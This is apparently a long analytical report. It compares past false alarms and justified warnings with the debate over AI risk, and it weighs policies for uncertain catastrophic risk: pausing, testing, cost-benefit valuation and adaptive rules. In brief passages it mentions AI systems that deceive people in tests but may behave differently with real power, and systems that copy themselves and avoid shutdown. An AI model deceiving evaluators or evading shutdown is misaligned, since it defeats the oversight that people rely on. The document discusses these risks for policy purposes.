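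The swine flu case shows why a false alarm isn't always a bad decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, it would have been worth the money at any chance of a pandemic above

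135 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 3.5%.

The vaccine also had side effects, and some people died after receiving it. Officials had vaccinated 40 million people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but other officials worried that they couldn't then distribute it fast enough. Because an injection can't be undone, his proposal would have made the false alarm much less harmful.

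### Leaded petrol: seventy years from warning to ban

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Newspapers called the additive "loony gas" because the victims had hallucinated. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson was more worried about the public, and warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

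Companies suspended sales of leaded gasoline while a US government committee investigated. It examined about 250 drivers, garage workers and others, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also recommended further research as the number of cars grew. For the next four decades, the lead industry paid for most of that research.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980 as they burned less leaded petrol. By then researchers had also shown that lead could harm children who had no obvious symptoms. One of them, Herbert Needleman, later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

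Henderson was right about both the hazard and how it would develop. A ban in 1926 would also have been fairly easy to reverse, since refiners could have put the lead back if it had proved safe, whereas lead can damage a child's brain permanently. But the case only partly supports fear as a guide. People were frightened when they saw workers losing their minds, and most stopped worrying once the factories became safer. They missed the less dramatic danger of lead in the air, which was invisible, did its harm slowly, and came from something they used every day.

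### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists could undo

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment.

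In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying kinds of experiment. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into detailed guidelines in 1976.

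Researchers then tested the fear and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* did badly in the human gut. In another experiment, they gave mice bacteria that carried the genes of a mouse virus, and the bacteria almost never passed on the infection. The institutes began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

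The original fear seems to have been unfounded for nearly all of these experiments, though governments still restrict work that could make dangerous germs worse. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, later said he regretted signing it. The precautions somewhat delayed research that proved very valuable, but the pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, and the scientists wrote rules that officials could loosen as evidence came in.

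People who want a pause in AI development often cite Asilomar. The comparison is encouraging in that scientists did stop voluntarily, but in 1974 only a few laboratories could do the work, and they faced hardly any commercial competition. The biologists could also use mice to test whether their fear was justified, without risking the catastrophe they were worried about. AI researchers can put a system in a simulated office and test whether it deceives people, but a system that behaves well there might not do so with real power.

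### Fukushima: the deaths that fear of radiation caused

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. Over 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, some from hypothermia or kidney failure. Yasumura (2025), in *Offsite Consequences of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, counts 2,333 disaster-related deaths due to evacuation in Fukushima and says radiation caused none of them. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation also found no documented harm to residents' health from radiation.

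Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...?*, studied three nursing homes outside the compulsory evacuation zone. The staff left with their residents within two weeks, partly because they feared radiation and partly because they were short of medicine and other supplies. The hurried move shortened the 191 residents' lives by a total of about 11,000 days, roughly 58 days each. If they had waited 90 days for a properly prepared place to go, the extra radiation would have shortened the lives of residents and staff by a combined 27 days. Even if they had stayed and received 100 millisieverts, five times the yearly dose at which the government ordered people to leave, the combined loss from radiation would have been 5,800 days.

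These figures don't show that everyone should have stayed. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that damaged buildings and a lack of staff often made staying impossible. "Disaster-related death" is also a legal category, which local committees apply without uniform standards when bereaved families ask for compensation, so the true number may be higher. Evacuation may also be part of the reason radiation did so little harm. According to Rappler, the United Nations committee said in 2013 that evacuation and sheltering had cut exposure by up to a factor of ten.

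Fear of radiation probably led to more deaths in Germany, where there had been no accident. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors almost immediately and two more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants to estimate what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. When they used a second method, based on readings from air monitors near the plants, their estimate of the damage from early deaths was about half as large.

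They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, much of it the value they placed on those lives. The closures also had benefits, since a closed reactor is much less likely to have an accident. The estimates they cite for the cost of the Fukushima disaster run up to $750 billion. For the closures to pay for themselves by preventing accidents like that, the ten reactors would have needed to have one about every

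750 ÷ 12 ≈ 63 years.

That would be one accident for every 630 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years combined and had two disasters on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A later version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even at €3 billion, the reactors would have had to be several times more dangerous than the historical average.

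Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, so it would be unfair to call the country's decision to phase it out nothing but panic. An earlier government had already negotiated a phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government delayed and then brought back after Fukushima. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, notes that 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. He suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power plant.

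People in both Japan and Germany feared a real hazard. A reactor melted down after experts had underestimated the chance of such a large tsunami. But most of the deaths from the accident came from what people did to avoid radiation, much as some Americans died on the roads after September 11 because they avoided flying. Japan kept many of its reactors able to restart, and the Pulitzer Center's *Fukushima at 15* (2026) reports that its government is pushing for more restarts. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 and has been dismantling its plants, so its decision would be far harder to reverse.

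### Covid-19: when experts diagnosed too much fear

In early 2020, several researchers who had taught the public about irrational fear applied their ideas to a new coronavirus. On 28 February, Cass Sunstein wrote in Bloomberg Opinion that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". His article, *Coronavirus panic caused by probability neglect*, relied mainly on the electric-shock experiment, in which people largely ignored the odds. He predicted that unless officials contained the disease soon, it would cause much more fear and economic disruption than the actual risk justified.

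*Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (Ritchie, 2020) collects other examples. Paul Slovic said people were paying attention to the deaths and ignoring the 98% or so who recovered. On 12 March, Gerd Gigerenzer compared the epidemic to swine flu in 2009, which had caused much fear in Europe but killed relatively few people there. Italy had just reported a total of 827 deaths. By the end of the month it had reported more than 10,000, and New York City was setting up makeshift morgues.

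Sunstein acknowledged that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, and he was probably right that most Americans had little chance of catching the virus that week. His mistake was to treat a growing risk as if it would stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is infected and the number of infected people doubles every three days. After a month, or ten doublings, about one person in a thousand is infected. Someone who worries in the first week about next month's risk might wrongly seem to be neglecting probability.

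On 26 March Sunstein published *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful* (Sunstein, 2020), which argued that the benefits of strict social distancing greatly exceeded its costs. According to Ritchie, it did not mention his earlier column. Sunstein deserves credit for changing his mind within a month. He did so because of information about the disease, and Ritchie thinks the discussion should have started with that information. Ritchie points out that psychologists could equally have diagnosed too little fear, since people tend to underestimate exponential growth and to believe what they hope is true.

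Many people who weren't psychologists made the same mistake. KFF Health News' *Many US health experts underestimated the coronavirus until it was too late* reports that scientists would have responded more aggressively if they had known how easily people without symptoms could spread the virus. On 7 March, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said hysteria and fear were a bigger problem than the virus. *Public Health's Single Biggest COVID-19 Risk Communication Failure* argues that officials gave too little warning because of a "fear of fear", an unjustified concern that people couldn't bear being frightened.

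People who feared the coronavirus in February 2020 were right about the danger. Many of the precautions that Sunstein thought excessive, such as cancelling a holiday, were also minor and easy to reverse. Later measures were more disruptive and harder to reverse. Children couldn't get back the months of school they had missed, even after schools reopened. Some of the harshest measures might have been shorter if governments had acted sooner, because an outbreak is easier to control while it is small.

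This case shows that someone who knows the psychology of fear well can misuse it. It doesn't refute the psychology, since people can neglect probabilities and still face a real danger. Sunstein inferred that people were too frightened largely because the disease was new and could be deadly. AI is also new and might be deadly, so by the same reasoning we would conclude that people fear it too much, whatever the real risk.

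### GPT-2: an early alarm about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that the AI was too dangerous to release. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work hard for others to check.

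OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, and said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two young researchers had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. No flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed, and critics of AI companies still cite the episode as an example of hype.

OpenAI was roughly right about the hazard, but several years early. GPT-2 often contradicted itself within a few paragraphs, so a propagandist would have gained little from it. Later models write much better, and criminals and governments use them for scams and propaganda. OpenAI has regularly reported closing accounts belonging to covert influence campaigns. Even so, AI-written text hasn't damaged public debate as much as some people expected in 2019, perhaps because propagandists could already hire plenty of writers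 cheaply and had more trouble finding readers.

The delay did little harm and was easy to end, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That is a good reason to release a model in stages even if the danger is unlikely. It is a weaker reason to withhold one indefinitely, since other people may build the same thing, as they did within months in this case.

The leading companies now offer most of their strongest models as online services, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The evidence behind some warnings has also improved. In 2019 OpenAI was mostly guessing how people would use a model that wrote fluent text. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026, it could point to security flaws the model had already found. Dismissing the second warning because the first came to little ignores that difference.

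### What the record leaves out

Any estimate from these cases of how likely it is that the alarm about AI is justified depends on which cases AI is compared to. Someone who counts AI as a new medium, like radio and comics, would conclude that the alarm will probably pass, while someone who counts it as an industrial product, like lead and asbestos, would expect that companies are underestimating the harm. Some of the worried forecasters in the 2023 collaboration were thinking of a third case, the arrival of humans on continents full of large mammals. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about how AI works, not just more cases, because the choice depends on which features of AI matter, such as whether it can harm people who never use it.

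A run of false alarms can mislead even when the past cases are well chosen. On 1 February 2020, a column in the Anchorage Daily News used the scares over Ebola and Zika to explain why people worry too much about some things. According to KFF Health News, the United States had enjoyed 20 years of good luck with new diseases, including SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika, and had learned the wrong lessons from it. Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, had already learned to test widely and isolate infected people quickly. If three in ten new-disease outbreaks were disastrous, a country would still get through five in a row without disaster about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so five escapes are only modest evidence that the next outbreak will be mild.

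Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Engineers say the repairs worked, while sceptics reply that countries that spent far less also had few failures. That comparison is the right kind of evidence, and it suggests at least some of the money was wasted. Nobody could make such a comparison for a worldwide pause in AI development, because every country would have paused.

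Forecasts of disaster are hard to judge afterwards if people acted to prevent the disaster. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London calculated that Covid would kill about 2.2 million Americans if nobody did anything to stop it. By November the toll was above 200,000, and Conversable Economist's *Revisiting March 2020* (2020) asked what had been wrong with the very high early estimates. The lower toll by itself neither refuted nor confirmed the calculation, because people had changed their behaviour a great deal. To judge such a forecast, we have to check its assumptions, such as how quickly the virus spreads and how many of the infected die.

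The last problem applies only to extinction. A society can study its history only if it has survived, so it will never find a case in which an alarm about extinction came true. Suppose 1,000 worlds each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 350 worlds survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 do. In both cases, historians in every surviving world will find records of ten alarms and no extinctions.

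Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can learn anything from their survival. Some say it is evidence of low risk, because more worlds survive when the risk is low. In this example, it would multiply the odds of the lower risk against the higher one by about 2.8. Others say that the survivors can't count their own survival as evidence, since they could never have observed anything else. Either way, they can learn from near misses and from disasters that killed only some people. A world that survived ten technologies with several narrow escapes has more reason to worry about the eleventh than a world that survived ten with no narrow escapes.

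## Choosing a policy when nobody knows the odds

A government can't learn from past alarms how likely an AI catastrophe is, and experts' estimates differ enormously, but it still has to choose a policy. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

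Someone who wants strict rules but can't say how likely the danger is might be neglecting probability, or might be following a sensible rule for cases where nobody knows the probability.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he knows the ball will land on his number about once in 37 spins. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people know what might happen but not how likely it is. John Maynard Keynes gave the examples of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

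In many cases, the odds are partly known. An official may be confident that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 5% without being able to say more. If a safety rule would be justified at 1%, she can adopt it without knowing the exact figure.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) applies this to government. A New Yorker may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but if he takes the subway to work, he must think an attack is unlikely. An official who does nothing about a danger is making a similar judgement. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should try to make better estimates, since they can't avoid making them.

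Cass Sunstein replies that choices reveal people's beliefs, but those beliefs may have no basis. He points out that his two dogs also make choices about cars and strangers. Phillips-Robins is right that every policy implies something about the odds. Working out the implied odds is worthwhile because they may be absurd, but we learn nothing new about AI by doing so.

### One decision under several rules

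Suppose a government must decide how to handle the next generation of AI systems. It can let companies proceed, let them proceed only if they test their systems and publish the results, or make them pause. Testing slows companies down a little but helps people notice a dangerous system early and limit the damage. The values below are invented, and 0 represents a world that stays roughly as it is.

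| Policy | If the systems are safe | If the systems are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with testing and disclosure | +90 | −400 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

A government would proceed if it cared only about the best possible outcome, but would pause if it followed maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

It could also treat the two columns as equally likely, since it knows no reason to favour either. Proceeding would then be worth −450 on average and testing −155, so it would pause. But "equally likely" is also a guess, and it depends on how people divide the possibilities. If they split the first column into "safe and useful" and "safe but disappointing", the chance of danger falls from a half to a third without any new evidence.

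If the government can estimate the probability of danger, *p*, it can compare the average results:

- Proceed: 100 − 1,100*p*
- Proceed with testing and disclosure: 90 − 490*p*
- Pause: 0

Proceeding is best if *p* is below about 1.6%, testing is best from there to about 18%, and pausing is best above that. An official who puts the danger at 2% and one who puts it at 15% should therefore both choose testing.

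These limits depend on the invented values. If both losses were a hundred times larger, pausing would be best at any probability above about 0.2%.

### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* attacked the precautionary principle but made an exception for catastrophes. He develops that exception in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), arguing that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is catastrophic.

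Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suits situations where people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept if they choose another option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be credible. He thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein remarks that this example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason for care in applying the rule to AI.

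Sunstein thinks the second condition rarely holds in real disputes. If a precaution took away nothing people cared about, nobody would argue over it. Strict limits on AI could deprive people of a great deal of money, health and safety. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. A government that ignored these questions and followed maximin might ban a technology that could earn $2 billion a year in order to rule out a loss of $10 million.

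Sunstein calls the resulting rule a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, officials may reasonably take strong protective measures if a genuine catastrophe is possible, nobody knows its probability, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible case, and he doubts that anyone has a good basis for saying whether its chance of doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. But he thinks that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and that officials should consider the best case as well as the worst.

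This qualifies Sunstein's earlier attack on fear. On his later view, a person who wants protection from AI but can't estimate the probability of harm isn't necessarily making a mistake, because there may be no reliable probability for her to neglect. She still has to compare the possible losses, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether she is afraid. Sunstein adds that strong precautions would help people to sleep at night, but that benefit is small compared with what people might lose from a long pause.

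Phillips-Robins rejects maximin even for catastrophes. He imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term side effect that the trials missed. Under maximin, a regulator would have to reject it. One could answer that this regulator knows the odds, so the rule doesn't apply.

His other objection, that no available policy completely rules out the worst case, is harder to answer. In the table, testing limits the damage from a dangerous system, but real tests would miss some dangerous systems altogether, so a loss of 1,000 would still be possible. It would also be possible under a pause if someone built such a system in secret. All three policies would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin wouldn't help choose among them. Sunstein's two questions would still be useful, but officials would also need some idea of how much each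 policy reduces the chance of disaster.

### Why "it's unlikely" doesn't answer a warning

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He hopes the title will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", because well-qualified people often forget this rule.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay the launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the risk at about 1 in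 100. Even on the engineers' figure, a typical launch would very probably succeed, but that did not justify ignoring a warning about this particular launch.

Price also notes that emergency doctors examine many healthy people for heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet a higher standard of proof. Price thinks people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI must therefore be far more certain than people who want it taken seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

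By this standard, *Nature*'s complaint about "fearmongering" did not answer the warnings. Price doubts that its editors had the expertise to dismiss them with enough confidence. Melanie Mitchell's phrase "very unlikely and speculative" is also inadequate, because it could mean 1% or one in a billion. But she did give a reason, which could show that the risk is extremely small if it is good enough.

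Price's rule helps people decide which dangers they can ignore, but not what to do about the rest. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would easily justify an investigation, but it wouldn't follow that governments should ban AI. A ban might have terrible effects of its own, and Price's rule applies to those too.

### What a smaller risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis can help to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, partly by looking at how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. That is close to the value that agencies have used in recent years. The United States has about 340 million people, so reducing the chance that they all die by 1 in 1,000 is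 worth

340 million × 1/1,000 × $13 million ≈ $4.4 trillion.

Reducing it by one in a million is worth about $4.4 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more cautious calculation. They consider any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people, so they give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. They use a population of 330 million and value each life at only $7 million. They also assume that the government pays at once but gets the benefit ten years later, and they discount it by 7% a year. Reducing the risk by 1 in 1,000 would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth

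181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

By one estimate, a decade of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. If the measures reduced the risk by that much, they would be well worth the money.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive today. Shulman and Thornley stress this because people who worry about extinction often appeal to the huge number of future people who would never exist. They object that this argument could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as building self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and that voters wouldn't accept such sacrifices.

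This calculation doesn't require anyone to be afraid, but the government needs a good reason to believe the figure of 1 in 1,000. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. For the total risk, they rely mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Narayanan and Kapoor would call both figures guesses. If the measures reduced the risk by only 1 in 10,000, they would be worth about $65 billion, far less than they cost.

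AI safety research is easier to justify because it is only a small part of the budget. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for work on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, this would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic can still argue that the work would reduce risk by less than that, or would do harm. A long halt to AI development would cost far more than $10 billion, so its supporters would have to show a much larger reduction in risk.

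### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If it is worth $4.4 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying, then ten thousand such dangers would justify spending $44 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. A government could go bankrupt trying to guard against every danger people can imagine. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In a version known as Pascal's mugging, someone makes a wild claim about an enormous harm or benefit, and its size seems to outweigh every reason to doubt the claim.

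Phillips-Robins describes an example from the judge Richard Posner. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could collapse the Earth into a very dense ball. If extinction is bad enough, even that chance might seem to justify banning accelerators.

Ignoring all very small probabilities causes trouble too, because it means refusing some trade that seems like an improvement. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably accept slightly worse odds to save vastly more people, and then do it again. After enough of these trades, they would be betting everything on a minuscule chance.

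Officials face a related problem when extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, the expected cost of climate change can then be infinite, which would imply that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid it. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should treat such totals as a rough guide and explain in words why a policy makes sense. He adds that a claim to save billions of lives should usually get a much lower probability than a claim to save ten, because such a large figure suggests someone has made a mistake.

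It also matters where a small probability comes from. Physicists could answer the worry about accelerators by pointing out that high-energy cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI. But most people who worry about AI aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate may be wrong, but people routinely insure their homes against much less likely events. Tiny probabilities are a more serious problem when judging individual policies. If someone says that a reporting rule would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, nobody can measure whether it did, so she needs to explain how the rule would help.

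### The cost of delay

Some people would die because of a pause in AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the dangers, makes a forceful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

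In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, building it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable, because this model leaves out a lot. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

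In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research reduces the danger over time. In many of them, the best plan is to develop very capable systems fairly quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using them widely, because researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study. He also finds that basing the launch date on test results works better than a fixed delay, because the launch can come earlier if the tests go well and later if they don't.

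In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom considers Bostrom's position a form of accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison to surgery is flawed partly because a patient chooses to have an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. He counts only people already alive, which makes extinction seem less bad than it would to anyone who cares about future generations.

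Still, a pause does have costs, and we can compare them with its benefits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved them all. Delaying it by a year would then save more lives than it cost only if the delay reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points.

Someone who expects a year of safety research to reduce the risk from 10% to 8% should support the delay on this count, but someone who thinks the risk is only 0.5% should oppose it. The assumption favours those who want to hurry, because new treatments would take time to reach people even if superintelligence discovered them immediately.

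### Rivals, and catastrophes on both sides

A country that pauses may also lose the race to a less careful one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Bostrom adds that developers might move their work underground or into the military. Computer chips and methods could also keep improving during a pause, which would make progress sudden and more dangerous when the pause ended.

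If a pause let a rival build a dangerous system without any tests, the pause's worst outcome in the table would be −1,000 instead of 0, and a government following maximin would choose testing instead of pausing. This argument holds only if testing doesn't slow the careful developers so much that the rival overtakes them anyway. The risk that a rival will keep building during a pause also gives countries a reason to seek one that covers their rivals and that inspectors can check, though Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat.

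Winter and Bullock also argue that AI could prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about many risky technologies.

Two possible catastrophes needn't be equally likely. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pandemics and about 0.1% for nuclear war. If those figures were right, even using AI to eliminate the other two dangers would remove much less risk than AI created. Someone with different estimates could reach the opposite conclusion, but they would have to justify those estimates rather than just say that there are dangers on both sides.

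### Rules that can change

Officials who don't know the odds can make rules that are easy to revise as they learn more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for new technologies. Officials would collect evidence on how a rule is working, update it at regular reviews, and plan for extreme scenarios. Because companies may find ways around a rule, officials should prepare to cope with some harm as well as try to prevent it.

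Governments often leave rules in place even when new evidence suggests they should change. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) explains that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that regulators tend to value stability over revision. An adaptive law therefore needs review dates and staff who can learn from the evidence.

*Evidence-First Regulation* proposes scheduled reviews too, along with a table in which officials state the value judgements behind their calculations. It suggests deciding when to stop refining a model based on how useful more information would be. In the invented example above, testing is the best policy whether the danger is 3% or 12%, so nobody needs to know which is right. More research would be worth paying for only if it might move the estimate below 1.6% or above 18%.

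Legislators could also pass laws now that would apply automatically once AI had particular effects, as an article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, suggests. For example, companies might need a licence once independent testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Such laws wouldn't help if the first visible effect were a catastrophe, so earlier warning signs would have to trigger them. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests that might trigger the laws.

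The International Center for Law & Economics argues instead that when regulators know little about a technology, detailed rules often do more harm than good, so restraint has value while people learn. This is good advice where people can correct their mistakes. But waiting helps people learn only if somebody collects the information, and AI companies have much of it.

Winter and Bullock try to satisfy both sides. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to prepare for it by hiring experts, protecting whistleblowers and making companies report what they know about the dangers. These measures would be useful whether the risk is small or large, and they would hardly slow AI down. California and New York have already passed laws that make the leading developers publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

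Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend almost unlimited money on this. They argue that AI matters so much that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost. That is close to the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging, since it ignores the size of the benefit.

Bullock (2026) expects some people to find these measures too weak and libertarians to fear that officials will misuse their new powers. In the invented example, anyone who puts the danger above 18% should want a pause. They can still support testing and disclosure as a first step, unless they think this would make voters believe the problem was solved.

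A government that builds up these powers still has to decide when to use them. Legislators could settle part of that now by writing down which test results would justify a pause, before an accident frightens them or a successful product makes them complacent.

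## What frightening messages do to opinion and law

Legislators answer to voters, so people who worry about AI try to warn voters. A true warning can still do harm because of the fear it causes. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone might decide that nothing can be done and stop listening, or might support the first law proposed. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns.

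### What makes a fear appeal work

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to act on it, such as a poster of a diseased lung that tells smokers to quit. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants in 248 separate samples. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would be more favourable than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

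The effect was larger under some conditions:

| Feature of the message | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| It assures people that the recommended action works or that they can do it | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| It asks for a single action, such as a vaccination, and not a lasting habit | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| It stresses both that the harm is severe and that it could happen to the reader | 0.39 | 0.12 (stresses neither) |

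The first row concerns what psychologists call efficacy. A woman worried about tetanus may believe that the vaccine works (response efficacy) and that she can get to a clinic (self-efficacy). Some theorists predicted that a frightening message would backfire if it didn't assure people of these things, because they would cope with the fear by denying the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without these assurances were weaker than messages with them, but still worked on average.

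Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of assurance separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference, but only one of the 84 papers varied that assurance independently, so it may still matter.

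In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages didn't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones, but the result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

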